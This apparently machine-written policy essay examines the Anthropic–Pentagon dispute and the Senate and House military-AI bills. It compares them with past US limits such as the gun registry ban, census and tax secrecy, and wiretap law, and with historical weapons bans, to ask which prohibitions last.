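OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The company accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes and published parts of the contract. Besides the clause against intentional domestic surveillance, the terms bar the military from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

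That clause depends largely on other rules. The main Pentagon policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment rather than human control. Trump has ordered Hegseth to rewrite it. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it signed, even if they later changed. If a court agreed, the 2023 directive would still apply to the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models after the Pentagon had replaced it, which would be a modest form of entrenchment. No court has yet had to decide the question.

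The word "intentionally" creates a similar weakness in the surveillance clause. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a foreign target's messages may learn what Americans wrote to that person without setting out to monitor them, and so may still be complying with the contract.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly agreed to any lawful use on classified systems a few days before OpenAI's deal. The Pentagon therefore had at least two willing suppliers when it turned against Anthropic.

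Companies also drop their own limits. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI's usage rules banned all "military and warfare" uses until the company deleted the ban in January 2024. Neither change needed a vote, and each came after the technology had improved and the government had become a more attractive customer. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they fit the pessimists' account well. Anthropic kept its exclusions even though doing so harmed the company considerably.

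The public can't enforce a supplier's terms either. If the military breached its contract by using a model to watch Americans, the people it watched would normally have no claim, since the contract is between the company and the government. The company may not find out, because it often can't see what users ask a model that runs on a classified network.

### Who should set the limit

Pentagon officials argued that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Voters can remove a president whose wars they oppose, but they have no say over a software company's executives. A supplier with a veto might also use it for worse reasons than Anthropic's, such as protecting its sales in another country.

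The argument is strong against a company that tries to approve missions one at a time, but weaker against fixed terms that the Pentagon could read before signing. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract without punishing the company, and most people would then have seen the dispute as an ordinary commercial disagreement.

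Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion, and one reason may last much longer than the other. It opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that doesn't depend on how good the model is. It objects to fully autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough. That argument weakens as the technology improves, and Anthropic is itself working to improve it.

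The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which sued over the NSA's wiretapping, concluded that people's privacy should not depend on which company supplies the government, and that Congress should write the limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, takes a similar view of lethal autonomous weapons, although it wants the Pentagon to adopt AI ambitiously. A statute binding every supplier would answer the Pentagon's complaint about private executives making these decisions, because elected legislators would make them instead.

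Getting Congress to act is difficult. The bill to require warrants for bought data passed the House in 2024 and went no further. A contract can set a limit while a legislature is still debating one. It can also prompt debate in the legislature, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

### From policy to statute

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, after the dispute became public. Just Security describes them as one of the first serious efforts in Congress to put safeguards around the military's use of AI. On 8 June Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate committees for defence policy and defence spending, introduced the most far-reaching one. Two days later the Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee included most of it in the committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill.

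The Senate text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The weapon must record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would be legally required to follow the directive's review process, test weapons against realistic opponents, and record failures and near misses in a central database.

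In exchange for this, the drafters supported the weapons themselves. The same text directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the draft bill would also create a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. This looks like Goldsmith's pattern, in which the executive keeps a power and accepts rules for using it.

The text absolutely prohibits only one use of AI, which is making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also wanted. American officials have shown no wish to let software decide on a launch, and in 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep that decision. The ban would therefore be easy to obey for now. Officials are more likely to want AI that helps planners choose targets.

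The text has two weaknesses that could matter if it becomes law. It does not mention the directive's waiver, so the Pentagon could argue that the deputy secretary may still waive the review for urgent needs. It also relies on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, for much of the testing. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds, which would leave it too little money to do much testing.

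The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, four times as long as Trump's memorandum allowed. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after a mistaken strike, when officers might otherwise blame the software, but the Pentagon would decide how much judgment those people must exercise.

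Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed statute might include a sunset clause of one or two years so that Congress could correct obsolete rules. This would make the limit less likely to last, because its defenders would have to find the votes to renew it, whereas agencies have to find them when a surveillance power is due to expire. California's ban on face recognition in body cameras expired that way. Congress could get the same flexibility by requiring a review of the rules without ending them automatically.

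Domestic surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other exclusion, has received less attention. Liang notes that the Senate committee's text is less specific about it than other Democrats' bills. The defence bill could even expand surveillance if supporters of Section 702 attach its renewal. That question was still unsettled on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The committee may have found autonomous weapons easier to write about because the Pentagon already had a policy to copy. No comparable policy governs when agencies may analyse purchased data about Americans.

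The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's draft (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final version (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The two houses do not appear to have agreed on a final version by early December, so the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons were still a proposal. If negotiators drop them, the Democrats who take control of both houses in January could try again, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

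The Pentagon is moving faster on autonomous weapons than on the rules for them. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the start of October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 2 December the project's leaders had issued a schedule for setting it up. The House text would give the Pentagon a full year after the bill became law to decide what rules such a command should follow.

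## Prohibitions that lasted, and what they had in common

Most limits on AI are too new to show whether they will last. But American law has for decades restricted other things that officials wanted, including a national list of gun owners, people's census answers and tax returns, and secret recordings of their phone calls. All of these limits have survived, though with changes. Governments have also tried to ban weapons for more than a century, and the results help show whether a limit can last even when the forbidden thing is useful.

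### A list of gun owners

When American police find a gun at a crime scene, they ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) who bought it. ATF has no searchable list of owners, so an analyst asks the manufacturer which distributor received the gun with that serial number, asks the distributor which shop received it, and then asks the shop for the buyer's name. *Firearms Data* (2016), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 373,349 such requests in one year. With a central list, ATF could answer most of them in seconds.

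The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) describes four provisions of federal law that forbid a federal gun registry. In 1978 ATF proposed that dealers report their sales every quarter, without buyers' names. Gun owners saw this as a step towards registration, and Congress barred the agency from spending money to centralise dealers' records. In 1986 the Firearms Owners' Protection Act prohibited any new regulation that would move those records to a government facility or set up a registry of guns, owners or sales. The 1993 law that introduced background checks bars officials from using the checks to create a registry. In 2000 a federal appeals court nevertheless let the FBI keep approved buyers' details for six months. The National Rifle Association, which had lost that case, had more success in Congress,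 which soon required the FBI to destroy the details within 24 hours.

The spending ban began as a rider, a condition attached to a yearly budget bill, so it expired every year. Gun owners had enough political influence to get it into a bill that Congress had to pass anyway. Congress renewed the ban each time until 2011, when it made the ban permanent by adding the word "hereafter". California's ban on face recognition in body cameras also had an expiry date, and it ended when that date came.

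The ban on using gun records faced its hardest test after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FBI wanted to check whether people it had detained had recently bought guns, and government lawyers advised that searching the background-check records would be lawful. The Justice Department still refused to allow the search, The New York Times reported that December. In the same weeks, the administration let the NSA wiretap without the court orders that FISA required. Congress had passed laws protecting both gun buyers and phone users, but only gun buyers had a mass organisation that could make a politician lose an election.

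Officials have still broken the ban in limited ways. GAO found that from 2000 ATF kept the sales records of eight closed firearms companies on one server at its tracing centre. Staff could search it only by serial number, but officials admitted that they could have reset it to search by buyer. From 2007 to 2009, ATF inspectors near the Mexican border also recorded pawnshop guns of the types that drug cartels preferred, though not who had bought them. ATF cancelled that programme after its own legal review, but deleted the data from both breaches only in March 2016, during GAO's audit. Three Republican members of Congress had requested the audit, an example of the scrutiny that a limit can get when it has organised defenders.

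ATF also applies the limit through how it stores records. Dealers who close for good must send the agency their records, and by June 2025 it held about 1.3 billion images of these records, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). The agency stores the images without character recognition, so nobody can search them for a name. If a dealer sends a hard drive, ATF converts the files into unsearchable images. Analysts sometimes look through thousands of pages to complete one trace.

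AI removes most of that obstacle because it can now read scanned forms cheaply. If reading one image cost a tenth of a cent, the whole archive would cost about $1.3 million. A ban on spending money to retrieve these records by name would still apply, but it would then depend entirely on officials obeying it.

For now the limit is getting tighter. In May 2026 ATF proposed to keep records for only 20 or 30 years instead of indefinitely. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published by the gun-control group Everytown, warns that this could hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year. ATF's figures are consistent with that estimate, since 49,920 of its 464,325 successful traces in the 2024 fiscal year used records more than 20 years old. A 30-year limit would have affected 29,377. Yet the pressure on ATF comes mostly from the gun-rights side. Knighton (2026), in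 *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*, on a gun-rights site, treated the records as a privacy risk after a hearing that November. The ban leaves some crimes unsolved, but it has lasted because the people who benefit from it care more, or at least vote on it more, than those it harms.

### Census answers in wartime

Census secrecy had no comparable defenders during World War II. Anderson and Seltzer (2006) trace its legal definition to the census law of 1929. Congress set this protection aside in March 1942 with Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which let the commerce secretary give other agencies individual people's answers for use "in connection with the conduct of war". The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the Census Bureau itself helped lobby for the change.

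By then the army was preparing to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the west coast. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, the bureau released block-by-block data that showed officials which neighbourhoods Japanese Americans lived in across seven states. Because block counts don't identify individuals, the old promise of secrecy gave little protection against this use. In August 1943 the Secret Service, investigating reported threats to President Roosevelt, asked for a list of the Japanese Americans in Washington. The bureau supplied 79 names with addresses and other personal details.

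The protection returned when the wartime provision expired in 1947, because the expiry date applied to the exception rather than the limit. The historian Margo Anderson notes that in 1976 Congress removed most of the remaining language that allowed the release of individual data.

The protection has been fairly strong since then. The Patriot Act let terrorism investigators obtain confidential records from federal education surveys, but in 2010 the Justice Department advised that it did not override census secrecy. However, officials can still use the counts. In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau gave security officials tables showing where Arab Americans lived, down to the postal code. This was legal because the figures were already public. For the 2020 census the bureau began adding small random errors to local counts so that nobody could use them to identify a household, though this protects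 individuals much better than it protects neighbourhoods.

The bureau has its own reason to defend secrecy, since people who distrust it will refuse to answer or will lie. That makes its lobbying in 1942 more worrying. Outsiders could not object because they did not know what the bureau had done. In 2000 Anderson and Seltzer discovered that it had released block data, and in 2007 they discovered that it had also released names. The bureau had no record of releasing the names, and the evidence was in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. A right to sue would not have helped people who died before anyone found the evidence.

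### Tax returns after Watergate

Until 1976 the president could decide which other agencies read Americans' tax returns. President Nixon's staff tried to have the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) investigate people on a list of political enemies, and in 1973 Nixon signed orders opening farmers' returns to the Agriculture Department. The Tax Reform Act of 1976 made returns secret unless Congress had written an exception. An official who unlawfully discloses a return can go to prison for up to five years. The taxpayer can also sue for at least $1,000 per disclosure, and since 1982 that suit has been against the government when a federal employee is at fault. FISA never gave wiretapped customers a similar right to sue the government for damages, as the Islamic charity learned on appeal.

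Congress has added many exceptions to the rule that tax returns are secret, for purposes from child support to terrorism investigations, but the main rule was intact when the Trump administration began its deportation campaign. The IRS has good addresses for millions of unauthorised immigrants because they pay taxes, partly because the agency had long assured them that it kept returns secret. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share data with the Department of Homeland Security, and its acting head, Melanie Krause, decided to resign. Tax law lets agents ask for a person's address in a criminal investigation, but they have to supply an address themselves and explain why they need the information.

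From July 2025 the IRS processed requests from immigration authorities covering as many as 1.28 million people. The agency handled the address requirement by accepting any request with a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if the number was not a real postal code (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). It had shared 47,289 records when a district judge blocked the policy that November.

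According to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026), a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the block on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". When Congress wrote the conditions in 1976, a person had to read each request, so the paperwork limited how many an agency could make. Software can check a million forms in an afternoon, and it will accept a meaningless number if its programmers let it. Legislators who want a condition to slow the government down probably now have to say so, for example by requiring a named official to approve each request.

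Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* notes that the court found the plaintiffs, who included a taxpayers' group and a small-business group, had standing. Most suits against the NSA failed on that issue. Here the agreement was public knowledge, so the plaintiffs did not need secret evidence to show that it existed. The ruling is preliminary, all three judges were Obama appointees, and the government can still ask the full court or the Supreme Court to reverse it.

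The other penalties did less. The minimum damages for 47,289 unlawful disclosures would come to about $47 million, but the law excuses disclosures that result from a good-faith misreading of the rules. The criminal penalty has worked best against people acting alone. In 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who had leaked Trump's tax records to the press, to the maximum five years. The staff who sent addresses to immigration agents, however, were following official policy, and the department that would have to prosecute them was defending that policy in court. The injunction was a success for the 1976 law because it stopped further sharing under the policy, but immigration agents already had the addresses.

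### Wiretaps with a judge's approval

Congress tried a flat ban on wiretapping before it allowed the practice under conditions. A 1934 law made it a crime to intercept a phone call and divulge what was said, and from 1937 the Supreme Court kept such evidence out of federal trials. The Justice Department then decided that the law allowed agents to listen as long as nobody disclosed what they heard outside the government. President Roosevelt approved wiretaps for national defence in 1940, and the FBI went on tapping phones for decades, including those of Martin Luther King Jr.

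The Wiretap Act of 1968 gave the police a lawful way to get what they wanted:

1. A senior prosecutor approves the application.
2. A judge has to find probable cause that the target is committing one of a list of crimes, and that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail.
3. The order lasts at most 30 days, and officers must try not to record irrelevant conversations.
4. Within 90 days of the end of the wiretap, the people named in the order normally learn about it.
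5. Courts must exclude calls that the police intercepted unlawfully. Illegal tapping is a crime, and its victims can sue.

In 1974 the Supreme Court applied the fifth step strictly. It threw out wiretap evidence because an assistant to the attorney general had approved the wiretap, when the law required approval from the attorney general or a specially designated deputy. Prosecutors stood to lose cases against hundreds of other defendants, and they have had a strong reason to get the paperwork right ever since. Defendants are also unusually good at enforcing the rules, because they have lawyers, know about the wiretap, and may go to prison if they don't challenge it.

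The 1968 Wiretap Act has lasted, but it has allowed a great deal of wiretapping. Judges authorised about 300 wiretaps in 1969, the first full year, and more than 4,000 in 2015. Congress has lengthened the list of crimes that can justify a wiretap many times. When it extended the Act to email and other electronic messages in 1986, it did not extend the Act's rule against using illegally intercepted communications as evidence to those messages. Someone who wanted no wiretaps at all would count this as a defeat. But the Act's conditions for wiretapping have held for nearly sixty years, while the flat ban of 1934 started to fail within a few years.

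The Act did not try to limit the president's national security powers, and Congress did not regulate national security wiretaps until 1978. Both laws require a judge's approval and make violations punishable by prison, but the Bush administration bypassed the 1978 law on a large scale, while the rules for ordinary criminal wiretaps stayed in place. Intelligence agencies rarely need to use intercepted conversations as evidence, so they lose little if judges exclude them.

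Many AI searches will resemble intelligence work in this respect. If Calder's police asked a model who was near all four pharmacies, they would treat the answer as a lead and then look for ordinary evidence. Drug agents have done something similar with tips from secret surveillance. Reuters reported in 2013 that the Drug Enforcement Administration had trained them to rebuild the case by other means and leave out the original source. An exclusion rule for AI searches would therefore need a notice requirement like the one from 1968.

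### Why some weapons bans held

Each of these American limits left officials another way to do most of their job, so limits may last only when the forbidden thing isn't very useful. Limits on weapons are a harder test, because an army at war has a very strong reason to break a rule and usually no court to stop it.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed past attempts at arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and concluded that a ban must be both desirable and feasible to succeed. Governments want a ban when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising enough to outweigh its military value. Feasibility depends on whether they can agree clearly on what to forbid, comply with the ban and check that others comply, and on how many of them have to take part.

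Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, considers six qualities of the weapons themselves: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Effective weapons that armies already use tend to resist regulation. Weapons that cause wounds doctors can't treat, or that disgust the public, are easier to restrict. Novelty seems to make regulation easier in some ways and harder in others, because a new weapon has few users to defend it but offers armies something they don't yet have.

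Limits on submarine warfare failed because obeying them meant giving up most of the weapon's effectiveness, even though the rule was clear and violations were easy to see. In 1930 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, and Germany accepted the rule in 1936. But a submarine is safe only while it is hidden. To obey, it had to surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship might sink it, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to save. A German submarine torpedoed a British passenger liner on the first day of Britain's war in 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg judges declined to base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on breaches of these rules, partly because the Allies had fought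 in the same way.

The first ban on poison gas failed. In 1899 governments promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, a method the ban did not cover, and soon both sides were firing gas shells. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons more broadly but let countries keep them. In the Second World War the main European armies had large stocks and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Each side feared retaliation, and gas was less useful than its reputation suggested, since masks reduced its effect, the wind could blow it back, and it slowed the advance of the army that used it.

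Fear of retaliation protects only those who can retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession and providing for inspections. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes but continued to use gas. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that, outside nuclear weapons, only one other major arms treaty besides the convention has required verification since 1945, and it no longer operates.

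The clearest success is a 1995 protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Governments agreed to it before any army had used such weapons widely, and campaigners compared the lasers to chemical weapons. Doctors couldn't repair the injury, which fits Watts's medical criterion. Armies also gave up very little, because they could still shoot enemy soldiers and use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

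Any temporary ban on AI is likely to end just as the technology begins to work, as an early ban on aerial bombing did. The 1899 Hague conference banned dropping explosives from balloons for only five years, because the delegates expected more accurate airships soon. By 1907, when a second conference tried to renew the ban, governments were more interested in flying, and several major powers never ratified the renewal. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911.

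Some bans weaken much later, when the need returns. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists the bans on land mines and cluster munitions among the successes of arms control, but stresses that even these have limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the land mine treaty because they want mines on their borders. The treaty had held while its members felt safe enough not to want the weapon, and these five left lawfully by giving the required notice.

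Usefulness clearly matters, but how hard a ban is to obey depends on the alternatives that remain. Gas had some military value, but armies could do without it because they had high explosive. Nothing else could do a submarine's work. The same reasoning may explain the American cases. ATF can trace a gun through the dealers, though slowly, and a detective who wants to listen to a suspect can ask a judge for permission.

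### Whether military AI fits the pattern

Weapons that choose their own targets do badly on nearly all of these criteria. They are useful, especially when an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator. Their victims have ordinary blast wounds, so the medical argument that helped to ban blinding lasers does not apply. Campaigners make a serious moral argument that no machine should decide to kill, but it has so far persuaded the public more than armies. A ban would also be hard to define, because few people would agree on how many seconds an operator needs to make a real decision about a target.

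Verification may be the worst problem. Two drones can look identical while only one has the software to attack without an operator, and a country could install that software in minutes once inspectors had left. Many governments and armed groups can also build cheap drones, so a ban would need wide agreement.

*Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016) applied the criteria to these systems and found signs of both tolerance and resistance. It concluded that governments were unlikely to accept a specific treaty soon, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. A decade later, armies know more, and what they have learned mostly makes them want the weapons. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a law review comment, argues from the history of land mines that rules on use would achieve more than a total ban. The Senate's draft defence bill takes the same approach.

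A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons fits the criteria far better. The prohibited act is clear, only nine countries have such weapons, and officers already do the job well enough. Verification would be poor because no country could inspect another's launch software, but each government has its own reasons for not wanting a computer to start a nuclear war. The history of blinding lasers suggests that such a ban is worth having while governments would give up little by accepting it, since they may want the technology more later.

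A party in office may limit surveillance of citizens because it expects its opponents to inherit the software after an election. This is the closest equivalent to fear of an enemy's retaliation, since a government that searches its own citizens' records provokes no foreign power. After Watergate, both American parties had reason to worry about who would read their tax returns. The restraint disappears if a party stops expecting to lose elections.

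### The cases compared

The table compares these limits on seven features that might have helped them last. "Substitute" means another way for officials to get most of what they wanted.

| Limit | Did it hold? | Clear line | Outside enforcer | Right to sue | Organised defenders | Substitute | Breaches easy to detect | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun registry ban | Mostly | Yes | Congress and its auditors | No | Yes, very strong | Tracing through dealers | By audit | Yearly until 2011 |
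| Census secrecy | Suspended 1942–1947 | Yes | Weak | No | No | Published counts | No | On the exception |
| Tax secrecy (1976) | Mostly, with a large breach in 2025 | Fairly | Courts | Yes | Some | Requests that meet the conditions | Partly | No |
| Wiretap ban (1934) | No | No | Courts, for trial evidence only | Not in the text | No | No | No | No |
| Wiretap Act (1968) | Yes, in criminal cases | Yes | Judges | Yes | Defence lawyers | A court order | Yes, because targets learn of it | No |
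| Submarine rules | No | Yes | None | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gas in war (1925) | Mostly, between equals | Yes | Enemies who could retaliate | No | Some | Explosives | Usually | No |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | None | No | Some | Guns and other lasers | Partly | No |
| Bombing from balloons | No | Yes | None | No | Few | Artillery, at short range | Yes | Five years |

A clear line seems to help, but the submarine rules had one and still failed. The right to sue appears in only two rows, and in both a court had the power to stop officials or exclude their evidence. Whether a substitute existed matches the outcomes better than any other feature, but it also depends most on judgement. For example, artillery could replace bombing from balloons at short range but could not reach a distant city, so the balloon ban could count either way. No feature is present in every limit that held and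 absent from every limit that failed.

Nine cases that people still write about are a poor sample of all the limits governments have set. A clear line could be common among surviving limits without helping them survive. If eight of ten surviving limits and 72 of 90 failed limits had one, the survival rate would be one in ten with or without it. The failures in the table help only a little, because they are famous too. Nobody has counted the limits that legislatures repealed with little argument or that officials ignored until everybody forgot them.

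Some prohibitions that seem to have lasted may already have failed. In 1999, a researcher would have found a census law that had protected people's answers since 1947, and nothing in the bureau's files about the 79 names.
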